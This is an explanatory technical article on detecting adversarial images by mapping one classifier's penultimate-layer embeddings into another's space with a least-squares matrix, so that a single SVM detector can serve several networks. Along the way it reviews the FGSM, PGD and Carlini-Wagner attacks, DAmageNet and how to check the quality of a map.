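# Detecting adversarial images with linear maps between the embedding spaces of image classifiers

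## Adversarial images, embeddings and a detector shared between networks

An adversarial example is an image that has been changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. One defence is a detector, a second and much simpler program that checks each incoming image and flags suspicious ones. A detector normally works for only one network, so an operator with five classifiers has to build five detectors. *Leveraging linear mapping for model-agnostic adversarial defense* (Jamil, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed building a detector for one network, then using a matrix to convert the internal vectors of the other networks into that network's format.

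### How a small change flips a label

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known adversarial example by adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories), labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which reproduces the example. The noise changed each input value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

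Goodfellow and his co-authors explained this by arguing that networks behave too much like linear functions of a very long list of numbers. In a unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can change every input by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. This raises the sum by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so if the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5.

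### The embedding

Most image classifiers split neatly into two parts. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, write the whole network as

v(x) = C f(x)

where x is the image. The function f, the feature extractor, covers every layer except the last and turns the image into a vector of d numbers. C is a matrix with one row per category. Multiplying C by the vector gives one score per category (the logits), and the category with the highest score is the label. Many networks also add a constant to each score, which fits the same formula if one appends a 1 to the vector and keeps the constants in an extra column of C.

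The *embedding* f(x) is the vector output by the network's penultimate layer. In ResNet-152, a widely used convolutional neural network (CNN, a design that scans an image with small filters), the embedding has 2,048 numbers. All the complicated processing happens in f, and the final classification step is a matrix multiplication.

This split is why a detector might work on embeddings. C stays fixed after training, so two images with the same embedding always get the same label, and an attacker who wants a different label has to change the embedding. However, the doctored panda's embedding might land exactly where the embeddings of real gibbons lie, in which case no detector could separate the two from the embedding alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

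### Three attacks

The attacks in this subsection assume that the attacker holds a full copy of the network, weights included, which makes them *white-box* attacks.

**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced this attack in the panda paper:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output for image x gets further from the correct label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each of these rates is positive or negative. If three pixel values have gradients of 0.3, −2.1 and 0.0004, and ε is 0.01, the attack adds 0.01 to the first and third and subtracts 0.01 from the second. The attack consists of this single step, which is crude but often enough to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs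 in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate to 87.15% with ε at 0.1.

**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** This attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.002, a pixel value that began at 0.500 stays between 0.490 and 0.510 however many steps the attacker takes. A single step from the original image with α equal to ε is the same as FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.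 The conjecture is unproven, but it helps explain why PGD became a standard test.

**Carlini-Wagner (C&W).** Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dropped the fixed limit on the perturbation and made its size part of what the attacker minimises. In the version that measures size by ordinary Euclidean distance, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

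minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty for failing to get the wrong label t that the attacker has picked:

g(x′) = max(highest score of any other category − score of category t, −κ)

(Carlini and Wagner call the penalty f, but f already stands for the feature extractor above.) If category t scores 4.0 and the best of the others scores 7.5, the penalty is 3.5. The penalty reaches zero once t catches up with the others. With κ at 0 it can fall no lower, so the optimiser can then improve only by shrinking δ. A larger κ pushes the optimiser towards a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label, because larger values tend to give larger changes.

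With κ at 0, the attack produces an image only just across the boundary into the wrong category, which in principle gives a detector less evidence than an image that PGD has pushed far past the boundary. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened labels, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

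### DAmageNet: adversarial images off the shelf

An image built to fool one network often fails to fool another. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) made C&W images against ResNet-50. These images fooled VGG-19, an older CNN, 54.2% of the time and the larger NASNet-Large 28.8% of the time. Researchers call an image that also fools other networks *transferable*.

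To get better transfer between networks, Chen and his co-authors attacked attention heat maps, which record how much each pixel contributes to a given label. The maps for one image look alike across quite different networks. Their attack weakens the map for the correct category relative to the map for the runner-up, and also raises the ordinary loss. They ran it on VGG-19 for all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and published the resulting images as DAmageNet. All 13 undefended classifiers in their test had error rates above 85% on it. The tradeoff is a larger perturbation, with a root-mean-square difference of 7.23 from the original images on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

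Two releases are called DAmageNet, and anyone repeating the 2023 experiments should check which one they have. *DAmageNet* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes 96,020 images with an average difference of about 3.8, smaller than in the 2020 release. Jamil and her co-authors cite the 2019 paper, but they describe an attack on heat maps and a set that corresponds to the ImageNet validation images, which fits the 2020 release. If they used the 2020 images, VGG-19, one of their classifiers, is a poor test of transfer because the images were made by attacking that architecture.

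### Detection and robust training

In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) divide defences into those that make the classifier harder to fool and those that leave it unchanged but try to catch malicious inputs before they do harm.

Robust training, the main method in the first family, runs attacks during training. Mądry and his co-authors express it as a min-max problem, in which training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the worst loss any permitted perturbation δ can cause. The inner maximisation is an attack, for which they use PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) but only 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Robust training also needed considerably larger networks than training on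 clean images alone.

Detection avoids retraining the classifier, which matters to anyone who runs a network they did not build. However, the operator has to accept the detector's mistakes. Some detectors learn only from clean images. *Supervised* detectors also learn from labelled adversarial images, which someone has to generate first.

The detector in the 2023 method is supervised. It comes from Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, who trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on values from a classifier's last two layers. A linear SVM gives an embedding z the score

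s(z) = w · z + b

where the vector w and the number b define a flat boundary between the two groups. Training picks the boundary with the widest possible margin on either side, while tolerating some points that fall on the wrong side. A high score means "probably adversarial". Gorbett and Blanchard reported good separation on three image datasets, for a mixture of adversarial, corrupted, unfamiliar and simply misclassified images. They also warned that an attack aimed at the penultimate layer itself would probably defeat the detector.

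### Reading a detection score

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a detector gives three adversarial images the scores 1.8, 0.9 and 0.2, and four clean images the scores 0.5, −0.1, −0.7 and −1.2. There are twelve pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, and the adversarial image scores higher in all but one (0.2 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

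That calculation used no threshold, but a working detector needs one. An operator who flags every image scoring above 0 catches all three adversarial images but also flags one clean image in four, a *false positive rate* of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the false positive rate to zero but misses one adversarial image. The detector's AUROC is the same whichever threshold the operator chooses, so a high AUROC is a poor guide to how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

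### Two networks and a confusing word

Sharing a detector involves two networks, and papers use the word "target" for either one. In attack papers, the target is the classifier that the attacker wants to fool. Carlini and Wagner call it the "target model", and Mądry and his co-authors call it the "target network". Jamil and her co-authors borrow their terms from work on mapping, where a map runs from a source to a target. They call the classifier under attack the source and the network that already has a detector the target. Naming each network by its role avoids this confusion.

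| Name by role | What it does | Name in the 2023 paper | Name in attack papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected network | Classifies the incoming images and is under attack | Source network | Target model |
| Reference network | Supplies the embedding space in which the detector is trained | Target network | No standard name |

The 2023 paper also calls the reference network's space the "canonical" space. The builder picks this network and uses its embeddings as the common format. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021), also from Colorado State University, used "canonical" for a single underlying space and argued that the embeddings of different face-recognition networks are all linear transformations of it. The detection method does not require finding such a space.

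### The method in four steps

Write fᵣ for the feature extractor of the reference network and fₚ for that of the protected network. The method then runs as follows.

1. Train a detector on the reference network. Collect embeddings fᵣ(x) for clean and adversarial images, and fit a linear SVM that tells them apart.
2. Fit a linear map. Pass images through both networks and find the matrix M that brings M fₚ(x) as close as possible to fᵣ(x), by least squares.
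3. Map the protected network's embeddings. When a new image arrives, compute fₚ(x) as usual and multiply it by M.
4. Score the result. Apply the SVM from step 1 to M fₚ(x) and flag the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

The reference network is not needed after step 2. The protected network already computes the embedding when it classifies the image, so the check adds little more than one matrix multiplication.

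Huma Jamil, Yajing Liu, Nathaniel Blanchard, Michael Kirby and Chris Peterson, all at Colorado State University, published the method in *Frontiers in Computer Science* on 30 October 2023. They wanted to avoid the most tedious part of Gorbett and Blanchard's approach, generating a set of attacks and training a new SVM for every network. They argue that with a shared detector, only the reference network needs that training data. However, they acknowledge that fitting M also takes data from each protected network. This reduces the saving.

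The idea is based on earlier evidence that different classifiers' embeddings of clean images are approximately linear transformations of one another. Much of that evidence comes from the same university, and Blanchard is an author of the mapping work, the SVM detector and the 2023 method, so the three are not independent.

Adversarial images make the mapping harder. An attacker who starts from one photograph and attacks two networks produces a different adversarial image for each. The image made to fool the protected network may not fool the reference network. A matrix could therefore preserve what a picture shows but lose the signs of tampering that the detector needs.

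## Fitting a linear map from one classifier's embeddings to another's

Ordinary linear regression fits the matrix M to pairs of embeddings, fₚ(x) and fᵣ(x), of the same image. The images don't need labels. The two networks can crop and resize an image differently, as long as both start from the same original.

### Least squares, with and without a penalty

Put the protected network's embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix P, which then has dₚ rows (the length of one embedding) and n columns (one per image). Do the same with the reference network's embeddings to get R, with dᵣ rows and n columns. Least squares picks the M that minimises ‖MP − R‖², the sum of all the squared errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives M P Pᵀ = R Pᵀ, and so

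M = R Pᵀ (P Pᵀ)⁻¹

as long as P Pᵀ has an inverse. M has dᵣ rows and dₚ columns.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, and three images have the embeddings 1, 2 and 3 in the protected network and 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0 in the reference network. Then R Pᵀ is 1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9 + 3 × 6.0 = 27.9, P Pᵀ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and M is 27.9 / 14, or about 1.99.

The two networks' embeddings usually have different averages, so the map needs a constant term. One way to add it is to append a 1 to every protected embedding, which gives M an extra column that holds the constant. Another is to subtract each network's average embedding, fit M on what is left, and set the constant to (average of R) − M × (average of P). The second way is better when the fit includes a penalty, because the first would shrink the constant for no reason.

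The penalty is for directions in which the protected embeddings hardly vary. Least squares divides by the spread of the data in each direction (a singular value of P, σ), so a direction with σ = 0.01 gets multiplied by 100, noise included. Ridge regression adds λ‖M‖² to the quantity being minimised, and the solution becomes

M = R Pᵀ (P Pᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The multiplier 1/σ turns into σ/(σ² + λ). With λ at 0.01, the weak direction's multiplier drops from 100 to about 1, while a direction with σ = 10 keeps its multiplier of 0.1 almost exactly. This seems worth having in a security tool, because an attacker may push embeddings in directions that ordinary photographs rarely use.

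The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which fits the map on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and keeps the value of λ that scores best. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), a comparison of vision and language models, searched values of λ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸. McNeely-White and colleagues also used ridge regression, but their printed formula leaves out λ and the squares, so the standard form above is a better starting point for repeating their work. Jamil and colleagues used plain least squares.

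### How many images the fit needs

A linear map from VGG-19's 4,096-dimensional embeddings to ResNet-152's 2,048-dimensional embeddings has 8,388,608 entries. Fitting it splits into 2,048 separate regressions, one for each number in the reference embedding, with 4,096 unknowns each. Every image supplies one equation to each regression, so the amount of data should be judged by the number of images per unknown in a single regression. The 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set provide about 12 images per unknown. With fewer than 4,096 images, P Pᵀ has no inverse, and in general infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly.

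Jamil and her co-authors divided the 50,000 validation images into three parts, one for fitting the map, one for training the SVM and one for evaluation, but did not state the sizes. If the parts were equal, they fitted the map on about 16,700 images, or four per unknown. McNeely-White and his co-authors used the 1.3 million ImageNet training images for fitting, which would give more than 300 per unknown for a map of this size.

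Four images per unknown are enough to fit the map, but it will still overfit noticeably. If the inputs are normally distributed, the noise is independent and the fit uses no penalty, the average error on the fitting data is lower than the true noise level by a fraction d/n, and the error on new data is higher by d/(n − d − 1). With d = 4,096 and n = 16,667, the fitting error is 25% below the noise level and the error on new images is 33% above it. At 1.3 million images, both figures are about 0.3%. Real embeddings are not normally distributed, so these figures are rough guides, but they are a good reason to score a map only on images left out of the fit.

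A map can be useful with far less data if the task is easy. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted maps between language models with up to 2,048 × 2,048 entries from only 128 text samples. A map succeeded on a held-out text if the text's mapped vector was closest to the same text's vector in the other model, out of 32 candidates. The 20 maps succeeded between 70% and 97% of the time, against 3% by chance. But a map can have a lot of error and still pick the right text out of 32. A detector has to detect a small displacement within one embedding, and this result is not evidence that 128 images would be enough for that.

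### Ten ImageNet networks with swapped classifiers

The main evidence that such maps work on clean images comes from McNeely-White and his co-authors. They took ten pretrained CNNs, from Inception-v1 (71.1% accuracy, 1,024-dimensional embeddings) to PNASNet-Large (82.9%, 4,320 dimensions), and fitted a map for every ordered pair. They then fed one network's mapped embeddings to the other network's classification matrix and measured accuracy on the validation images:

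label = the category with the highest score in Cᵣ M fₚ(x)

Here Cᵣ is the reference network's classification matrix. The fit did not use the image labels or either network's classification matrix, so it did not optimize M for classification accuracy.

| Embeddings from | Classifier from | Accuracy with own classifier | Accuracy after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | ResNet-v2-152 | 82.94% | 82.46% |
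| ResNet-v2-152 | PNASNet-Large | 78.70% | 75.45% |
| Inception-v1 | Inception-v2 | 71.06% | 62.86% |
| PNASNet-Large, untrained | PNASNet-Large | 0.07% | 5.47% |
| PNASNet-Large | PNASNet-Large, untrained | 82.94% | 0.07% |

Across all the maps, the median change in accuracy was −1.90% relative to the embeddings' accuracy with their own classifier. The worst change was −11.6%, and the biggest losses occurred among the least accurate networks.

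ResNet-v2-152's classifier gets 78.70% accuracy on its own embeddings and 82.46% on embeddings mapped from PNASNet-Large. The higher score comes from PNASNet-Large's embeddings, which separate the categories better than ResNet's do and get 82.94% with their own classifier. The map preserves most of that advantage but doesn't add to it.

The untrained network, used as a control, has PNASNet-Large's architecture but random weights. After mapping, its embeddings reached at most about 5% accuracy. This is about fifty times better than guessing among 1,000 categories, so even random layers preserve some usable information about an image. But it is far below the accuracy of any trained network, so the architecture and the flexibility of a large matrix can't account for the main result.

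The same team repeated the experiment with four face-recognition networks with 512-dimensional embeddings. These networks compare two faces by the angle between their embeddings and have no fixed list of categories. Some of them were trained on different photographs of different people. The researchers fitted each map on 2,700 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person, and tested whether the mapped system could tell matching faces from non-matching ones. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0% with a map, but was close to chance without one.

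In the worst case, accuracy fell by 1.0%, from 99.47% to 98.48%, which nearly tripled the error rate from 0.53% to 1.52%. Still, one objection to the ImageNet result doesn't apply to the face result, because the face models have no shared classification matrix through which a meaningless map could score well.

### A map that keeps every label and ignores the reference network

McNeely-White and his co-authors raised that objection themselves and proved it. Let Cₚ and Cᵣ be the two classification matrices, each with K rows for K categories. Suppose Cᵣ has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. (This requires K ≤ dᵣ, and it held for all their ImageNet networks.) Then Cᵣ Cᵣᵀ is an invertible K × K matrix, and one can define the pseudoinverse

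Cᵣ⁺ = Cᵣᵀ (Cᵣ Cᵣᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying by Cᵣ on the left gives Cᵣ Cᵣ⁺ = Cᵣ Cᵣᵀ (Cᵣ Cᵣᵀ)⁻¹ = I. Now set M* = Cᵣ⁺ Cₚ. For every image x,

Cᵣ M* fₚ(x) = Cᵣ Cᵣ⁺ Cₚ fₚ(x) = Cₚ fₚ(x)

The mapped system produces exactly the same scores as the protected network, so it has the same accuracy. If the networks add constants bₚ and bᵣ to their scores, adding Cᵣ⁺(bₚ − bᵣ) to the mapped embedding corrects for the difference.

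The reference network's feature extractor fᵣ appears nowhere in this proof. It could output random numbers and the accuracy would be the same.

A small case shows what goes wrong. Take two categories, a protected network with 2-dimensional embeddings and a reference network with 3-dimensional ones:

Cₚ = [3 1; 1 4], Cᵣ = [1 0 0; 0 2 0]

Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix. The pseudoinverse of Cᵣ is [1 0; 0 0.5; 0 0], so M* = [3 1; 0.5 2; 0 0]. An image with the protected embedding (1, 2) has scores (5, 9). The map sends this embedding to (5, 4.5, 0), and multiplying by Cᵣ gives the same scores, (5, 9). The map sets the third coordinate to zero for every image, even if that coordinate varies in the reference network's own embeddings.

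This matters more for a detector than for a classifier. ResNet-152 has 2,048-dimensional embeddings and 1,000 categories, so if its classification matrix has full row rank there are 1,048 independent directions that have no effect on any score. M* puts nothing in them. An SVM trained on real ResNet-152 embeddings is free to use those directions, and after M* that part of its evidence would always read zero. The rest of w can be written as Cᵣᵀa for some list of weights a, and then

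w · M* fₚ(x) = a · Cᵣ M* fₚ(x) = a · Cₚ fₚ(x)

The carried detector would be nothing more than a weighted sum of the protected network's own category scores.

Least squares would produce M* only by coincidence, because it fits the map to the embeddings without using the classification matrices. In the last row of the table, the fitted map from PNASNet-Large into the untrained network scored 0.07%, whereas M* would have kept the full 82.94%, because a random matrix of that shape has full row rank almost surely. So the high accuracies of the fitted maps are evidence that the embeddings are similar. However, accuracy depends only on the directions that affect the category scores, so a map could be badly wrong in the other 1,048 without losing any accuracy.

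Training a map to get the labels right is worse still. Researchers often do this when they study *stitching*, in which the first layers of one network feed the last layers of another. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small networks stitched this way could reach high accuracy even when the joined layers were far apart, and suspected that the map was finding some other input that happened to work. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested that suspicion in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, using ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. In one check, a similarity measure had to pick out a layer as most similar to itself, which is a very basic requirement. Maps trained on labels passed for 63.75% of the ResNet layers and 24.17% of the transformer layers, while least-squares maps passed for all of them.

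Their explanation is that training the map on labels produces vectors unlike those the receiving network normally computes, but which still trigger the right label. A detector carried over by such a map would not work, since the SVM has only learned where normal and adversarial embeddings lie. They also found that it matters how a least-squares map is scored. When they matched layers between separately trained ResNets, scoring by the error between the vectors identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time, while scoring by accuracy after mapping did so only 66.39% of the time. These were intermediate layers, so the figures may not carry over to the penultimate layer, but, like the algebra, they support both fitting and judging M on embeddings.

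### Why two networks might agree up to a matrix

McNeely-White and his co-authors cite a theorem from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, as the basis for what they saw. The theorem applies to networks that compute each category's probability by exponentiating its score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all categories, as ordinary classifiers do. If two such networks have embeddings of the same length d and give identical probabilities for every input, then, under a condition on the number of categories, one network's embeddings are an invertible matrix times the other's.

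The proof is short. Write c(y) for the row of C that belongs to category y. The logarithm of the ratio between two categories' probabilities is the difference between their scores, (c(y) − c(y₀)) · f(x). If the networks agree on all probabilities, they agree on these differences:

(cₚ(y) − cₚ(y₀)) · fₚ(x) = (cᵣ(y) − cᵣ(y₀)) · fᵣ(x)

Stacking the equations for d categories other than y₀ gives Dₚ fₚ(x) = Dᵣ fᵣ(x), where Dₚ and Dᵣ are d × d matrices of row differences. If both matrices are invertible, fᵣ(x) = Dᵣ⁻¹ Dₚ fₚ(x), so fᵣ(x) is a linear function of fₚ(x).

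Getting d differences takes at least d + 1 categories. None of the ten CNNs in the experiments meets this condition, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and their embeddings all have 1,024 dimensions or more. ResNet-152, for example, would need 2,049 categories. Roeder and his co-authors tested ordinary supervised classification only on a simulated problem with 18 categories and 2-dimensional embeddings. Their image experiments used a self-supervised network on CIFAR-10, where linear similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

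*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the condition fails or the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. Its results are about language models but also apply to classifiers of the same form. In that case, if two networks give equal probabilities, only the projections of their embeddings onto the subspace that affects the output must be linearly related. With 1,000 categories, that subspace has at most 999 dimensions, one fewer than the number of scores, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A ResNet-152 embedding has 2,048 dimensions, so two networks could compute unrelated things in at least 1,049 of them and still agree on every probability.

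The other assumption, that the two networks give identical probabilities, never holds for separately trained networks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee linearly related embeddings. They built pairs of networks whose category clusters sit in a different order, then lengthened the category vectors c(y) so that both networks became very confident. The gap between the two sets of probabilities (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) shrank from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the embeddings stayed as unrelated as before, with an average canonical correlation of about 0.001 (1 means that a linear map relates them perfectly). This can happen because a confident network gives almost no probability to the wrong categories, so its probabilities contain little information about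 how those categories are arranged.

Two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 2-dimensional embeddings had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other.

This shouldn't be read as a prediction about full-size ImageNet classifiers, because the proof, like Roeder's, assumes more categories than dimensions. A matrix can't generally move ten clusters on a plane to arbitrary new positions, but it can do so for 1,000 clusters in 2,048 dimensions if their centres are linearly independent. A linear map can then always match the centres, but it may not match how images of the same category differ from one another, and a detector could well depend on those differences. Nielsen and her co-authors also found, on synthetic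 data, that wider networks learned more similar embeddings, which fits the good results with large CNNs.

Neither theorem settles whether linear maps work between ImageNet classifiers, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) reports a useful experiment from outside Colorado State University. Moayeri and colleagues fitted linear maps with a constant term between a varied set of vision models on ImageNet, including models trained without labels and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. The maps did well on held-out images, both in accuracy and in the share of variance they explained, though maps from shorter embeddings to longer ones did worse.

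*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) is the closest precedent for applying one model's detector to another model's embeddings, though it uses language models. It trained a linear classifier on one model's embeddings, mapped a second model's embeddings into the same space and applied the classifier there. Accuracy was largely preserved, as was the AUROC for detecting text from outside the training distribution. However, that text was not optimised to be misclassified, as an adversarial input is.

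*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) gives reason for caution about linear fits. It used one vision model to simulate answers to an odd-one-out task about pictures of objects, then fitted a separate linear transformation for each candidate model to predict those answers. The best predictor was often not the model that had generated them. The fits could even blur broader differences between kinds of model. Since a flexible matrix can make different embeddings look alike, there is reason to want stronger checks than a good score.

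### Checking a fit

Jamil and her co-authors judged their maps by mean squared error, which sums the squared differences between the mapped and true embeddings over the coordinates and averages the result over images. On CIFAR-10 the lowest values were 0.003 for maps into GoogLeNet and 0.004 for maps into MobileNet. These values are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the embeddings. Dividing a network's embeddings by 10 and multiplying its classification matrix by 10 leaves the network's behavior unchanged, but reduces the error of any map into it by a factor of 100. The error also tends to grow with the number of coordinates. Raw errors therefore can't be compared between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, but they can be compared between maps into the same reference network on the same images, so VGG-19's high error among the maps into ResNet-152 is meaningful.

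The remedy is to divide by the variance of the reference embeddings, on images that the fit did not use:

unexplained share = Σ ‖M fₚ(x) − fᵣ(x)‖² / Σ ‖fᵣ(x) − f̄ᵣ‖²

where f̄ᵣ is the average reference embedding and M includes the constant term. Zero is a perfect map. A value of 1 is what one would get by ignoring the image and always predicting the average. One minus this share is the familiar R². An error of 0.003 is excellent if the variance (summed the same way) is 0.3, since the map then misses 1%. If the variance is 0.004, the map misses 75%.

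The share can exceed 1, and R² can fall far below zero, when the scale is off. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports an R² of −58.8 for a linear readout fitted on one style of synthetic image and applied to another, although its predictions correlated with the right answers at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. The features had different scales in the two styles. Researchers who get such a result should try rescaling before they conclude that the map has failed. But the wrong scale would still harm a detector with a fixed threshold.

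An average over all directions can also hide the one direction that matters. The SVM reads an embedding only through w · z, so the builder should compute the same share for that single number:

Σ (w · M fₚ(x) − w · fᵣ(x))² / Σ (w · fᵣ(x) − w · f̄ᵣ)²

If the direction of w carries 1% of the total variance, a map can lose it completely and still have an R² of 0.99. Checking whether the map preserves this direction takes almost no extra computation once the SVM has been trained. Whether to use clean or adversarial images for the check is a decision to make when training the detector.

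Two controls help show whether a good score is meaningful. The first repeats the fit with an untrained copy of the protected network, as McNeely-White and his co-authors did. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* the untrained networks' correlations were 0.07 and 0.10, well below the trained network's. The second shuffles the pairs, so that each protected embedding is matched with the reference embedding of a different image. With 4,096 unknowns and 16,667 images, a shuffled fit would still explain about 25% of the variance in its own fitting data by chance, but it should explain none on held-out images. If it does explain some, the same photographs are probably in both sets, perhaps clean in one and attacked in the other.

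The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output, and M's rank can't exceed the smaller of its two dimensions. A map from Inception-v1's 1,024 dimensions into ResNet-152's 2,048 therefore reaches at most half of the directions in the reference space, however many images are used in the fit. This probably explains why Moayeri and his co-authors got worse results when mapping shorter embeddings to longer ones. The effective rank is often lower still. The singular values of P show how many directions the protected embeddings use, and a long tail of tiny values means that the ridge penalty has a substantial effect on the fit.

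## Training the detector and applying it to a second network

Jamil and colleagues give the full procedure, including testing, in Algorithm 1. Their ImageNet networks were pretrained on the ImageNet training images, so the researchers used only the validation images and attacked versions of them for the map and the detector.

### Algorithm 1

1. Split the photographs into three sets, called map, svm and val. Compute both networks' embeddings of the clean and attacked images in each set.
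2. Train a linear SVM on the reference network's embeddings of the svm set.
3. Fit M by least squares on the map set.
4. Multiply the protected network's val embeddings by M, and compute the mean squared error against the reference network's val embeddings.
5. Give the SVM these mapped embeddings in place of the reference network's own, and measure how well it separates clean from adversarial.

Training the SVM in step 2 means choosing w and b to minimise

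½‖w‖² + β Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is +1 for an adversarial image and −1 for a clean one, and β sets the cost of mistakes. An adversarial image with a score of 1.8 adds nothing to the sum, one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.8, and one with a score of −0.5 adds 1.5.

A photograph and its attacked versions are nearly the same picture, so they should stay in the same set to keep the validation set independent of the other two.

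Jamil and colleagues describe the three-way split only for ImageNet. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the test images both to fit and to assess the map, and they don't say whether they divided the images first. If they didn't, they measured the reported CIFAR-10 errors on images used in the fit, and those errors are somewhat too low.

### Gorbett and Blanchard's detector

The SVM in step 2 is a simplified version of the one Gorbett and Blanchard built. They had noticed that a network's internal activations looked different for images it classified correctly than for images it misclassified, and they tested whether a flat boundary could separate the two. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, their SVM took 2,058 numbers as input, made up of the 2,048 numbers of the embedding followed by the ten category probabilities sorted by size. Sorting preserves how confident the network was but not which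 category got which probability.

Jamil and her co-authors dropped the probabilities and kept only the embedding. They describe the earlier work as showing that the penultimate layer is enough by itself, although the published detector used both layers. The probabilities aren't a linear function of the embedding, so dropping them preserves the simple algebra of a purely linear detector.

The penultimate layer is also convenient because it is small. ResNet-50's first layer of activations has 802,816 values, and a matrix between two layers of that size would have about 640 billion entries. McNeely-White and his co-authors had also already shown that linear maps work at the penultimate layer on clean images.

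On CIFAR-10, Gorbett and Blanchard's SVM had an AUROC of 0.980 for FGSM, 0.991 for the Euclidean version of C&W and 1.0 for PGD. On ImageNet, it separated FGSM images from clean ones perfectly but did worse on C&W. The AUROC for the Euclidean version was above 0.9, but a threshold that caught 95% of attacked images also flagged 23.6% of clean ones.

These figures come from a favourable selection of images. Gorbett and Blanchard kept an attacked image only if the network had labelled the original correctly and the attacked version wrongly, and they compared these with clean images that the network had labelled correctly. Jamil and her co-authors don't mention such a filter. Their EfficientNet-B0 still labelled 39.31% of the FGSM images on CIFAR-10 correctly, so without a filter the "adversarial" group would include many failed attacks. An operator may want to flag failed attacks too, but detecting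 them is a different task.

Gorbett and Blanchard attribute the good separation to the large number of dimensions. But in 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate any 2,049 images, however they are labeled. Perfect separation of the training images is therefore weak evidence that the detector works, unless there are many more images than dimensions. Gorbett and Blanchard used five-fold cross-validation, which tests the SVM on images left out of training.

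Their other experiments suggest that the SVM learns features of particular attacks more than a general sign of tampering. When they trained it on misclassified, corrupted and unfamiliar images and tested it on FGSM images, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.822. A linear SVM also separated FGSM images from corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.981, so the two groups occupy different regions of the space.

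On average, the network gave its wrong label for a PGD image almost 100% probability, compared with about 80% for its correct labels on clean ImageNet photographs. It tended to have low confidence on the other kinds of bad input. A detector trained on all kinds of input together missed PGD images, and transferring a detector to a second network does not fix such gaps. Gorbett and Blanchard advise training a separate detector for PGD images.

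### On-off patterns as an alternative signal

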